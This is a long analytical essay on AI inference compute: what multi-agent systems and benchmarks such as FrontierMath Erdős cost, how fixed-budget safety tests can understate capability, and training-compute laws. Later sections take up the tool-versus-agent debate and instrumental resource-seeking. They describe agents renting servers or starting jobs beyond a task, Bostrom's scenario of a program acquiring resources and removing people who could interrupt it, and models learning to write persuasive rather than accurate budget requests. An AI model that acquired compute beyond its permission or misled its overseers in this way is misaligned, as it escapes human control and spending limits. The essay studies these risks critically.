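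The same mechanism lets a few people supervise a lot of work. Zhang cites an Anthropic project in which sixteen copies of Claude, working in parallel, built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The project took roughly 2,000 sessions and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, with one engineer supervising. One person can start and review the average of four or five workflows a day, but probably can't follow them step by step. A port is easier to supervise than a new product in one respect, because the existing program shows how the new version should behave.

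Checks of that kind catch only some mistakes. Lean confirmed that each proof in the project of Lu and colleagues was valid, but not that the agents had proved the right theorem. Early on, the agents adopted an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases. They had built many later results on it before a human review caught the problem, and removing the assumption meant reorganising much of the work. They also wrote about 2,000 lines of code and a whole blueprint chapter about cases with no physical meaning, which cost about $180 at the project's average of $89 per thousand lines. Each of the six rounds of human review found 10 to 30 issues.

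### Bills that arise elsewhere

An agent's usage record may not include all the resources used by a long-running job. A short command that rents a server, starts a large build or trains another model adds only a few dozen tokens to the record, while the main charge appears on a cloud provider's bill, perhaps after the session has ended. A rented server may keep running after the agent stops, until somebody shuts it down.

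Lu and colleagues documented their project carefully, but their cost records were still split between two machines. The logs cover February 6 to June 29, 2026, and show $20,206 in model charges for the whole library of proofs. The researchers estimate that the main theorem accounted for $5,548 of this, scaling the total according to the amount of code. The agents read 28.6 billion tokens and wrote 108 million, a ratio of about 265 to 1, although most of the input was text that the providers had already processed and stored.

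The $20,206 leaves out two kinds of work. Some agents ran on a fixed-price ChatGPT subscription, so the log lists their cost as $0. At OpenAI's ordinary prices, they would have cost about $1,594, bringing the total to $21,800. From mid-March onward, a separate system of automated agents reviewed and repaired proposed changes. It was billed separately, and the paper doesn't report its cost. Each new proposal from the main system started a review there, so the orchestrator's decisions also raised the cost of that system.

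## Capability and cost when computation varies

A bill of about $20,000 for a library of proofs is easier to judge if one knows what half the money would have bought. Benchmark scores raise the same question, because a model's score depends partly on how much computation it used. Evaluations of agents rarely report their cost, according to Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

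### The price of one more success

Suppose a model at low effort costs $0.20 per task and succeeds 60% of the time, while at high effort it costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time. Over 100 tasks, low effort gives 60 successes for $20 and high effort gives 80 for $100. The extra $80 buys 20 more successes, so each additional success costs $4, much more than the high-effort average of $1.25 per success. High effort is worth using instead of low effort only if a success is worth more than $4.

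If software can check the results, the retry rule that Sun and colleagues tested reaches 80% for less than running every task at high effort. Running all 100 tasks at low effort costs $20, and rerunning the 40 failures at high effort costs another $40. If high effort can solve everything that low effort solves, this gives 80 successes for $60, and the 20 successes added by the retries cost $2 each.

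A single score is therefore one point on a curve of score against computation, and the slope of that curve varies widely. As the earlier comparisons of effort levels showed, more computation can raise a score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

A curve also needs a unit of cost, such as tokens or dollars. The research organisation Epoch AI runs one mathematics benchmark with a limit of a million output tokens per attempt and another with a limit of $300, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026). If one model's output is priced at $10 per million tokens and another's at $40, the second model can spend four times as much money under the token limit, and the first can write four times as many tokens under the dollar limit.

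For agents, the cost of input can matter more than the cost of output. In a pilot by Yang and Shi, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens at $40 per million and reads 570,000 at $5 per million, the run costs $3.25. If stored results cut the price of input to a tenth, the run costs about $0.69. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that evaluations differ in whether they count stored tokens and how they price input. One report could therefore give $3.25 and another $0.69 for the same run.

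### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark that includes a budget in its definition. A model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The benchmark contains 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so that software can check the proof.

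Epoch AI tested five models in this way. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The researchers also tried the same version of Astra less systematically, with larger budgets and varied agent setups. Counting the benchmark run, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000. The benchmark run solved two of them for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each, and the other three cost about $67,000 each.

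Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list what each successful attempt cost. Sorting those costs gives a rough curve for each problem:

| Problem | Solved for $100 or less | $200 or less | $300 or less | Any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 2 of 6 attempts | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
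| 571 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With a limit of $100, Astra would probably have scored 0% or 1% on the benchmark and been hard to distinguish from the other four models. The curve is only approximate, because the setup varied between attempts and a model told it has a smaller budget may work differently.

Astra's 3% average is closer to reliably solving 3% of the problems and having no chance on the rest than to having a 3% chance on every problem. If it had a 3% chance on each, enough repetition would solve most of them. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and it failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems that the researchers tried at least twice. Extra spending made a difference on the three problems with mixed results, which Astra solved in four of ten attempts, with each success costing more than $300.

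Adamczewski and Bloom disclose that their software undercounted Astra's costs. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. The researchers later corrected the score by excluding a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. The figure of roughly $20,000 for the run fits a strict $300 limit, but 65 failures at the real prices would cost more than $35,000. On that basis, the run solved three problems for about $37,000, and the two solutions found later cost over $90,000 each.

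The error also affected the tool that showed Astra how much of its budget remained. When Astra had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $140 still available. Astra paced its work by that figure, and the researchers acknowledge that it might have behaved differently with the correct one. When a model adjusts its own work, its score can depend on the advisory limit it is shown as well as the hard limit that stops it.

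The Lean requirement also lowers scores, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Without knowing the cost of those solutions, it is impossible to tell how much better models contributed and how much larger budgets did.

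### Do subagents add ability or only spend more?

In a 2025 report on its Research feature, Anthropic said that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 40% to 76% would count as about 90%. On one question about board members of technology companies, the team found the answers, while the single agent searched for them slowly, one at a time, and failed.

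The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If the tasks were comparable, a team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

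The 80% figure is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a single agent with the same number of tokens would get the same result. The effect of additional tokens also depends on the model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

A fairer comparison gives a single agent and a team the same total computation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this as a choice between scaling up one agent and scaling out across many. Its model of a single agent uses an exponent, β, to describe how strongly performance responds to more computation. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent's error is proportional to x^(−β), where x is the computation it receives. Dividing the total equally among ten agents then multiplies each agent's error by 10^β, which is about 3.2 if β is 0.5 and about 1.3 if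 β is 0.1. Each agent's error therefore rises only slightly when a single agent has almost stopped benefiting from extra computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Suppose one agent reads a file and sends a summary to another, which answers a question. Anyone with the file could write the same summary and answer from it, so the best possible answer from the file is at least as good as the best possible answer from the summary. In information theory this follows from the data processing inequality,

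I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where Y is the correct answer, C is the full context, M is a message produced from C, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The result assumes that the single agent makes the best possible use of its context, but real models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela show that the guarantee fails when a single agent can't make full use of what it has read, so a team that filters the material may do better. The argument also assumes that every message derives from context the single agent already has, so it doesn't cover subagents that find new information, as Anthropic's do.

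Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require combining several facts. They gave a single agent and each of five kinds of team the same total budget of thinking tokens. The figures below are averages over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, agents carry out the steps of a plan one after another, and in the debate team, two agents criticise each other's answers.

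| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |

At 100 tokens, debate looked clearly better than a single agent, but neither a single agent nor a team could reason usefully with so few tokens. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

The budget was harder to equalise on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. A single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the amount requested, while a team produced more because it made several calls. This difference could make teams look better than they were, even under equal limits.

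### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

The averages hide large differences between tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and 260 configurations in all. In independent teams, agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

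| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

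The relative change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and teams. Teams did better on financial questions because one agent could study regulation while another studied company filings and a third studied operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

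Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but their efficiency figures make it doubtful that total computation was equal. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many of the tokens counted in that measure. If the teams did use more computation in total, the table makes them look better than they would with equal computation, and the losses in its lower rows are more reliable than the gains in its upper rows.

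The paper also proposes a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from dividing two estimated coefficients, 0.040 by 0.236, and converting the result to a success rate. The first coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second loses significance when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination had only 20 tasks and a margin of error of about 20 points. In the table, adding agents slightly improved results on office tasks even though the single-agent baseline was 62.9%, above the threshold.

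Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service, in which an agent talks to a customer and follows a company's written policy. The team of agents they tested had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy adviser. They counted every token the three wrote in a conversation, including hidden reasoning, and capped the total at a limit based on the single agent's use.

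In about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and service domain, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a ceiling, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

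The team's design may explain part of this failure. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent executed only about a quarter of the changes it was told to make exactly as ordered. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment. Their results are strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against using subagents in customer service generally.

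Whether a team outperforms a single agent also depends on how capable the individual agents are. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator trained to design a whole team before any work starts. With a weak model as the subagent, teams beat a single agent on most kinds of task, but not on long chains of steps that each depended on the one before. With a stronger model, the advantage faded, except on tasks containing planted false notes, where teams kept a large lead. A single agent often accepted the notes, and its accuracy fell almost to zero, while a team could assign an agent to reconcile conflicting answers.

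Ke and colleagues trained the orchestrator on tasks of the same kind but gave the single agent no extra training. They also don't describe holding the two to the same token budget. The gains could therefore come from training or extra tokens as well as from dividing the work. On a web-browsing test, their system typically ran three or four searching agents per question but scored only slightly higher than one such agent (11.0% against 8.6%).

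FrontierMath Erdős let its models start subagents and gave them persistent memory and a to-do list. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an agent with these features was no more accurate than a basic one on an earlier set of open problems. They included the features because later models might make better use of them.

In October 2026, Anthropic advised companies to consider merging many of their subagents into one agent. In its comparisons at several large customers, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools only when it needed them often produced better results than a team of subagents, and in many cases it was faster and cost less. One customer's single agent ran about twice as fast as its team. Anthropic attributes many unnecessary subagents to company structure, because each department had built its own. Anthropic published no data with the advice, so it is best read as a report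 of experience.

Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work whose details the main agent can discard, for jobs where a long context measurably harms performance, and for agents that struggle with too many tools or conflicting instructions. The first two uses fit the findings of Kim and colleagues and the theory of Tran and Kiela. The evidence on tools is mixed, since Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to lose efficiency on tasks with many tools.

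### What a safety test at one budget can show

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A success shows that the model has the ability at the computation budget tested, but a failure is much weaker evidence about the model's abilities because someone else may use more computation. Longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, but a person with a larger budget can always use less of it. Apart from measurement error, then, a score at one budget is a lower bound on what the model can achieve at higher ones.

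The average cost of a success may be more informative than the score. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $40. If attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, a success costs $800 on average. A 5% score looks reassuring, but $800 is little to a criminal who expects to gain $50,000. The score would also be 5% if the model always succeeded on one network in twenty and never on the others, but then repeating a failed attack would achieve nothing. The Erdős results show why testers need several attempts at each task to tell these cases apart.

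A model that chooses its own effort may also score below a safety threshold that it would pass with more effort. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds on 70% of certain tasks. The model from the start of this section scores 60% when tested at low effort, so the policy doesn't require the safeguards, but any user who raises the effort setting gets 80%. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to hide what it can do.

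Raising the hard limit helps only if the model is reaching it. In the FrontierMath Erdős run, every failed attempt ran out of budget, so a larger budget might have changed the result. Tran and Kiela's single Gemini agents stopped well short of their budget, so raising it would probably have made little difference. Evaluators therefore need to record how much computation each attempt used and how many attempts reached the limit.

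When a model stops early, evaluators can try to make it work longer, but the outcome is hard to predict. Tran and Kiela added a prompt that told the model to identify ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. With a budget of 500 tokens, the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one set of questions from 39.1% to 42.3% and lowered it on the other from 60.0% to 45.0%. Raising the effort setting can also fail if the token limit stays the same. Ke and colleagues found that higher effort did not improve results under a default limit of 512 tokens, because the reasoning hit the limit more often.

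The choice between one agent and a team can matter as much as the effort setting. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent scored 34.9% on financial analysis, while a centralised team scored 63.1%. Testing only a single agent would have understated the model's ability there, as testing only a team would have on the planning tasks. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator has to try both, then repeat the best arrangement on new tasks, since the highest of several scores is partly luck.

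### Laws that count training compute

Some laws use the amount of computation spent on training to determine which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Running a model adds nothing to this total, so the model's legal status is the same whether it answers in 200 tokens or directs a hundred subagents for a week. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a job of a billion tokens on a model with 70 billion weights takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about one seventy-thousandth of the EU threshold. Even if the law counted one job of that size toward the total, it would hardly change which models exceed the threshold.

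In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a shift towards inference compute could undermine governance based on training-compute thresholds. If developers increase capability by spending more compute on each task after release, a model below the threshold may do work that regulators expected only from models above it. Ord also sees effects that could reduce risk. The first systems to match human workers might be so expensive to run that they spread slowly, and stolen or freely released weights would be less useful to people without the hardware to run them at length.

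His conclusions are less definite when a developer uses inference during training, for example by having a model work at length on problems and training its successor on the results. Much of that computation can count towards a legal threshold, because the EU includes computation used to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data. The successor may then need fewer tokens to reach similar answers, which makes the same capability cheaper to use.

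Defenders of training thresholds reply that the thresholds were never meant to measure danger precisely. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which predates Ord's essay, describes them as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A regulator can apply the filter before a model is released, and capability tests can then determine what safeguards it needs. Inference compute is less suitable for this because it depends on how each customer uses the model after release.

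Extra inference can't fully replace a better model, which also supports the thresholds. With the same $300 per problem, four of the five models in the Erdős test solved nothing, and Anthropic gained more from a newer model than from doubling the token budget. Neither result isolates the effect of training compute, since newer models also differ in data and training methods.

A threshold based on training compute can miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous only when someone runs it with a lot of computation. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including evaluations of its capabilities. But if those evaluations used little computation, they could miss the danger too.

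## Whether choosing one's own computation is a form of agency

Regulators and evaluators can set a budget for a model, but the model still decides how much of it to use. Whether this makes the model an agent depends on the definition. Developers use the word for any model that calls tools in a loop. In an older debate about AI safety, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person's approval, while a tool only gives people information to act on. Some people in that debate expected tools to be much safer. But if an efficient tool has to control its own computation, and controlling computation is a form of agency, developers who want efficient tools will end up building agents.

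### The argument from efficiency

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will beat tools at reasoning as well as at acting. Applied to computation, the argument runs as follows. Some inputs need more computation than others. A system that can choose the amount for each input does at least as well as one that can't, because it could always choose the fixed amount. Choosing the amount is an action that a system can learn like any other. Users and developers prefer the better system, so they will let it control its own computation.

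The amount of computation is one of several things a learning system can control. During a single run, a network can also choose which parts of the input to examine and when to consult an outside memory. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how much to change its weights after each one. It can request new data, such as more photos of cats if it has seen mostly dogs. A learning system can design the next network, and an agent can run experiments in the world. Gwern sees layers rather than a sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and expects a system to do better the more layers it controls.

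On this view, a halting unit and a robot that runs experiments differ only in degree. Each level still needs its own evidence, because a network that benefits from choosing its number of steps may not benefit from choosing its training data.

### Testing each step

Experiments support the claim that some inputs need more computation than others. AERA, for example, lost accuracy when Wang and colleagues shuffled its stopping points among the questions. But the benefit of matching computation to the input can be tiny, as it was in Wu and colleagues' looped models.

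Gwern calls the next step a trivial proof. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except communicating, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If F is the set of policies that use a fixed amount of computation, A is the larger set that includes adaptive ones, and V(π) is the value of a policy π, then

max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over F

The inequality compares the best policy in each set, but training may not find the best one. Suppose a fixed 2,000 tokens per question gives 70% accuracy, and dividing the same total ideally among the questions gives 78%. A model that falls 12 points short of the ideal scores 66%, which is worse than the fixed rule.

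Gwern's essay itself states this condition. The system needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it has to operate long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the effort. In Fan and colleagues' longest exams, the models hadn't learned when acting doesn't help, and splitting the tokens equally worked better than letting them choose. Gwern acknowledges that flexible systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but expects them to perform better eventually, by a margin that probably grows with larger datasets and harder tasks.

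Models can clearly learn some of these choices, such as which reasoning mode to use or when to start subagents. The evidence is weaker for choices about a whole job, such as picking an effort level from a task description or deciding when an orchestrator should stop.

The essay's main point about user preferences is that people are slow. If human checks account for half the delay in a trading system, making the program infinitely fast at most doubles the system's speed. Vendors have moved towards letting models decide, and Anthropic and Google have withdrawn manual token budgets. But ChatGPT's automatic router became less prominent, and Claude Code users asked for a high default that they could lower themselves. They wanted the model to adapt within a level they controlled.

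Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that adaptive computation is worth having. It doesn't show that the model itself must do the adapting. Zhai and colleagues used a classifier to choose how much computation to spend, and Sun and colleagues used a retry rule, both outside the model. One of Gwern's examples is a medical trial that stops once the results are clear and may need only a fraction of the usual number of patients. A statistician writes the stopping rule before the trial begins, and a clerk could apply it without using any judgment about when to stop.

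One could reply that a router which learns to make such choices is itself an agent, so the agency has only moved to the router. The essay uses "agent" broadly enough to allow this, since it says that even a numerical solver "can be considered a kind of agent". In that broad sense, the argument is plausible but not alarming. The safety worry concerns systems that act in the world for their own ends, and a preference for efficient computation doesn't by itself make a system do that.

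### Tools that only report

Much of this debate goes back to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which distinguishes agents from tools. An agent is a program that calculates which action would score best on some measure and then executes it. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. On this view, programmers could build a program with the same intelligence that doesn't execute the actions it identifies.

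Deciding how much to compute fits this scheme badly, because the action is itself more calculation. A route planner that needed permission for every step of its search would have to ask before it had anything to report. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, points out that Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes. A planner can save work by accepting a route that is only close to the shortest, so even a standard example of a tool has a rule for when to stop searching. He adds that most software acts without asking the user for approval, as when a computer moves memory from one program to another.

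The distinction between tools and agents still holds if a tool may manage its own calculation but not act outside it. Starting subagents or renting a server is then hard to classify, because these actions extend the calculation but also have effects elsewhere. Karnofsky discusses a similar problem with data. A tool treats its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it reports why and suggests how to collect it. People can later drop some of the checks in areas where experience shows the system works as intended. A tool could likewise report that 50 more subagents would improve an answer, and wait for approval.

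Waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of a job's time as models get faster. Suppose a job has 40 decisions about computation, each followed by a minute of computation, and a person takes a minute to approve each one. The job takes 80 minutes with approval and 40 without. If the computation speeds up tenfold, the job takes 44 minutes with approval and 4 without, so approval makes it eleven times as long. This supports Gwern's prediction that people will drop the checks. They could instead approve the total amount of computation once, which takes a minute and still limits the job.

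*Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason to doubt that tools will stay tools. It imagines asking a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. The best plan for almost any goal may then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would stop. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still be to make it an agent.

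That argument applies only to a planner whose options include changes to itself. Google Maps isn't one, because its options are roads. A coding model asked to design an automated system might well recommend giving a model more autonomy, but that could simply be good engineering advice. The danger would come from an owner who follows the advice without checking it, or from a system that conceals what the plan does.

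### Services with bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that society can get everything it wants from advanced AI without building a general agent. He proposes a collection of services, each with a task of limited scope and duration. Some of them would develop new services. To find the board members of a list of companies, one service could search, another check the names and a third put them in a table. Some services may be agents, but no agent has to direct the whole system. Developers would keep several outside controls, including the allocation of computing resources.

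He also expects efficiency to narrow what a system does. Developers who optimise a component for its task will remove wasted modelling and search, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Gwern argues nearly the reverse, that pursuing efficiency produces more agency.

Which effect dominates depends partly on the training objective. As with the length rewards described earlier, optimisation removes waste only if the developer's objective penalises it, as Gwern also notes.

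Another objection is that boundaries between services can lower performance, because no component can adjust the whole. Anthropic's advice to merge many subagents into one gives this objection some support, but the merged agents still handled defined business tasks. The advice is therefore evidence against dividing work too finely, but little evidence about whether anyone needs an agent with open-ended goals.

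Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that services working together could behave like an agent even if nobody intended it. He considers systems built to make as much money as possible an especially difficult problem, because their task has no natural end.

### Five borderline cases

The systems below all adjust their own computation, but they differ in how they set the amount and in what the choice affects.

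| System | How it sets the amount | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical solver | A programmer's formula | Its own steps |
| Network with a halting unit | A rule learned from errors and a price per step | Its own steps |
| Reasoning model | Habits learned from rewards, adjusted by the prompt | The length of its own text |
| Orchestrator that starts 100 agents | Training on task results, or instructions in a prompt | Other agents and the tools they use |
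| Agent that asks for a larger budget | A request to a person | The limit itself, if the person agrees |

A numerical solver might trace a comet's path by calculating its position at one moment after another. It takes long steps far from the sun, where the path is nearly straight, and short ones close to it. After each trial step, it estimates the error and compares it with a tolerance set by the user. If the error grows with the fourth power of the step size h, the solver uses

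new h = h · (tolerance / error)^(1/4)

When the error is 16 times the tolerance, the solver halves the step and tries again. Adapting the step size saves a great deal of computation, but the formula would give the same step size if electricity became ten times as expensive or if no one needed to know the comet's path anymore.

A halting unit learns its rule for when to stop, so its behaviour reflects a trade-off between error and computation. In adaptive computation time, however, the unit can only continue or stop, and changing the penalty on computation has no effect until someone retrains the network. A reasoning model is more flexible, because it can respond to a lower effort setting or a sentence about cost, and it can choose between methods. But until it calls a tool, its choice affects only its own text, the bill and how long the user waits.

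The orchestrator's choice has wider effects because each of the 100 agents may open files, send requests to websites or change code, and each decides how much more work to do. Starting 100 agents may take no more skill than reasoning for another 50,000 tokens. For an overseer, the main difference is that something can now go wrong in 100 places.

The agent that asks for a larger budget comes closest to Karnofsky's tool, even though it sounds the most like a person with ambitions. It reports that more computation would help and leaves the decision to someone else. An orchestrator that starts 100 agents without asking is further from that tool. A request for more computation is safe only if it is accurate. If training rewards a model whenever a person approves its request, the model may learn to write persuasive requests instead of accurate ones. Yudkowsky raises this problem for planning tools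 in general, because a program that chooses explanations for their effect on the user is already acting on the user.

Choosing one's own computation is therefore a weak form of agency. It becomes more significant as the system gains options, responds to the consequences of its choices, and affects things outside its own run. Knowing which of these properties a model has is more useful to an overseer than deciding whether it is "really" an agent.

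### Computation as a means to other goals

A separate claim is that a goal-directed system would try to get more computation whatever its goal. Computation would then be an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. The usual sources are a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Drexler's list of the instrumental goals Bostrom discusses includes self-preservation, greater intelligence and acquiring resources. Karnofsky objects that Omohundro's paper seems to assume from the start that the system is an agent.

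In a passage quoted by Gwern, Bostrom's book describes how a program searching for a solution may also plan the search, including where to look and how to use its computing resources. If the program is capable enough, it might find a plan that starts by acquiring more of those resources and removing anyone who could interrupt it.

A learned stopping rule divides a supply of computation that someone else provides, and it lacks most of what a system needs to increase that supply. The system needs suitable actions, such as a tool for renting servers, and permission or some other means to use them. It has to predict that these actions will help, or have been rewarded for them in training. The extra computation also has to improve the system's score on its objective, after subtracting any penalty for computation, within the period that the objective covers.

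A length penalty reduces such a gain, but only for the resources it counts. The reward described earlier gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts 0.01 for every thousand tokens. If 5,000 more tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of success from 60% to 70%, the expected gain is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If a 20-token command starts a large outside job that raises the chance by the same amount, the gain is 0.10 − 0.0002, or almost 0.10. Training would favour the command over the extra reasoning even if the job cost far more money. If the reward also subtracted 0.12 for the job, starting it would lose about 0.02, and training would discourage it.

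In this example, the system learns to acquire computation without any general drive towards resources. Drexler similarly distinguishes a "tropism", a tendency that emerges from local incentives, from the will of a single agent. For example, an economy accumulates computers although no one plans the total. Such a tendency can still use a lot of computation or cause harm, but a better penalty on computation might correct it, whereas an agent that planned to acquire resources might try to get around the penalty.

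Drexler's main reply to Bostrom is that resource-seeking follows only from goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, so acquiring a data centre would waste effort. He also recounts a counterexample from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess leads to a plan to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

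The chess goal is narrow in subject but sets no limit on how much computation is worth using, and the same is true of many useful tasks. A request to prove an open conjecture concerns a single statement, but almost any increase in computation might improve the chance of success. Such a task is bounded in the sense Drexler's argument needs only if its objective penalizes computation or specifies what result is good enough.

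A hard limit on spending doesn't by itself reduce an agent's incentive to acquire more computation. An agent with a $300 budget and no penalty for spending in its objective can't exceed the limit while the enforcement works, but getting around the limit would still improve its chance of success. If the objective included a suitable penalty, more computation would at some point stop being worth acquiring.

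### Evidence of excess use

Reports of models using more computation than a task needed are common, but they don't show that the models sought resources. Poor judgement of difficulty could explain both the large numbers of subagents started by early versions of Anthropic's Research feature and Kimi K2's persistence on software problems it couldn't solve. Rewards such as Moonshot AI's bonus for starting subagents can also encourage overuse directly.

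Models also leave computation unused, as Tran and Kiela's single Gemini agents did. On the Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra paced its spending to the budget it was shown, although more money might have helped it. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a strong, general drive to obtain computation, but it is compatible with a weaker tendency that appears only in some settings.

A system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, could provide more direct evidence. An anecdote about an agent that launched too many jobs would not be enough, because the cause might be a vague instruction, the lack of a price on computation or a fault in the scaffolding. The card would have to report how often the behaviour occurred, what the model had permission to use, and whether the prompt told it to succeed by any means. Results from such a prompt show what a model can do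 under pressure but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

A better test would give an agent several unrelated tasks, each with a clear end, and an optional tool for obtaining more servers. Testers could vary the servers' price and tell the agent in some runs that no more work would follow. An agent with a poor stopping rule would waste computation on the current task. It would be much stronger evidence of resource-seeking if an agent kept acquiring servers after finishing, across different goals and despite a high price.

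## Limiting what a system of agents can spend

An overseer can limit how much computation a system of agents uses without knowing why the system would use more. Developers can limit tokens, steps, time, money or the number of agents, but most of these limits don't cap total computation on their own.

### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | The length of one response | The number of calls |
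| Steps per agent | The number of calls one agent makes | The tokens in each call and the number of agents |
| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | How many agents work during that time |
| Agents at once | How fast the system can use tokens | How many agents start as others finish |
| Depth of delegation | The number of layers of agents | The number of agents in each layer |
| Money per account | The total charged to that account | Which job uses it, and charges to other accounts |

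A time limit doesn't cap the total number of tokens a system of agents can use. If each agent uses 200,000 tokens an hour, a job with a one-hour limit can use 200,000 tokens with one agent, 20 million with 100 agents and 200 million with 1,000. A limit on critical steps doesn't cap total tokens either.

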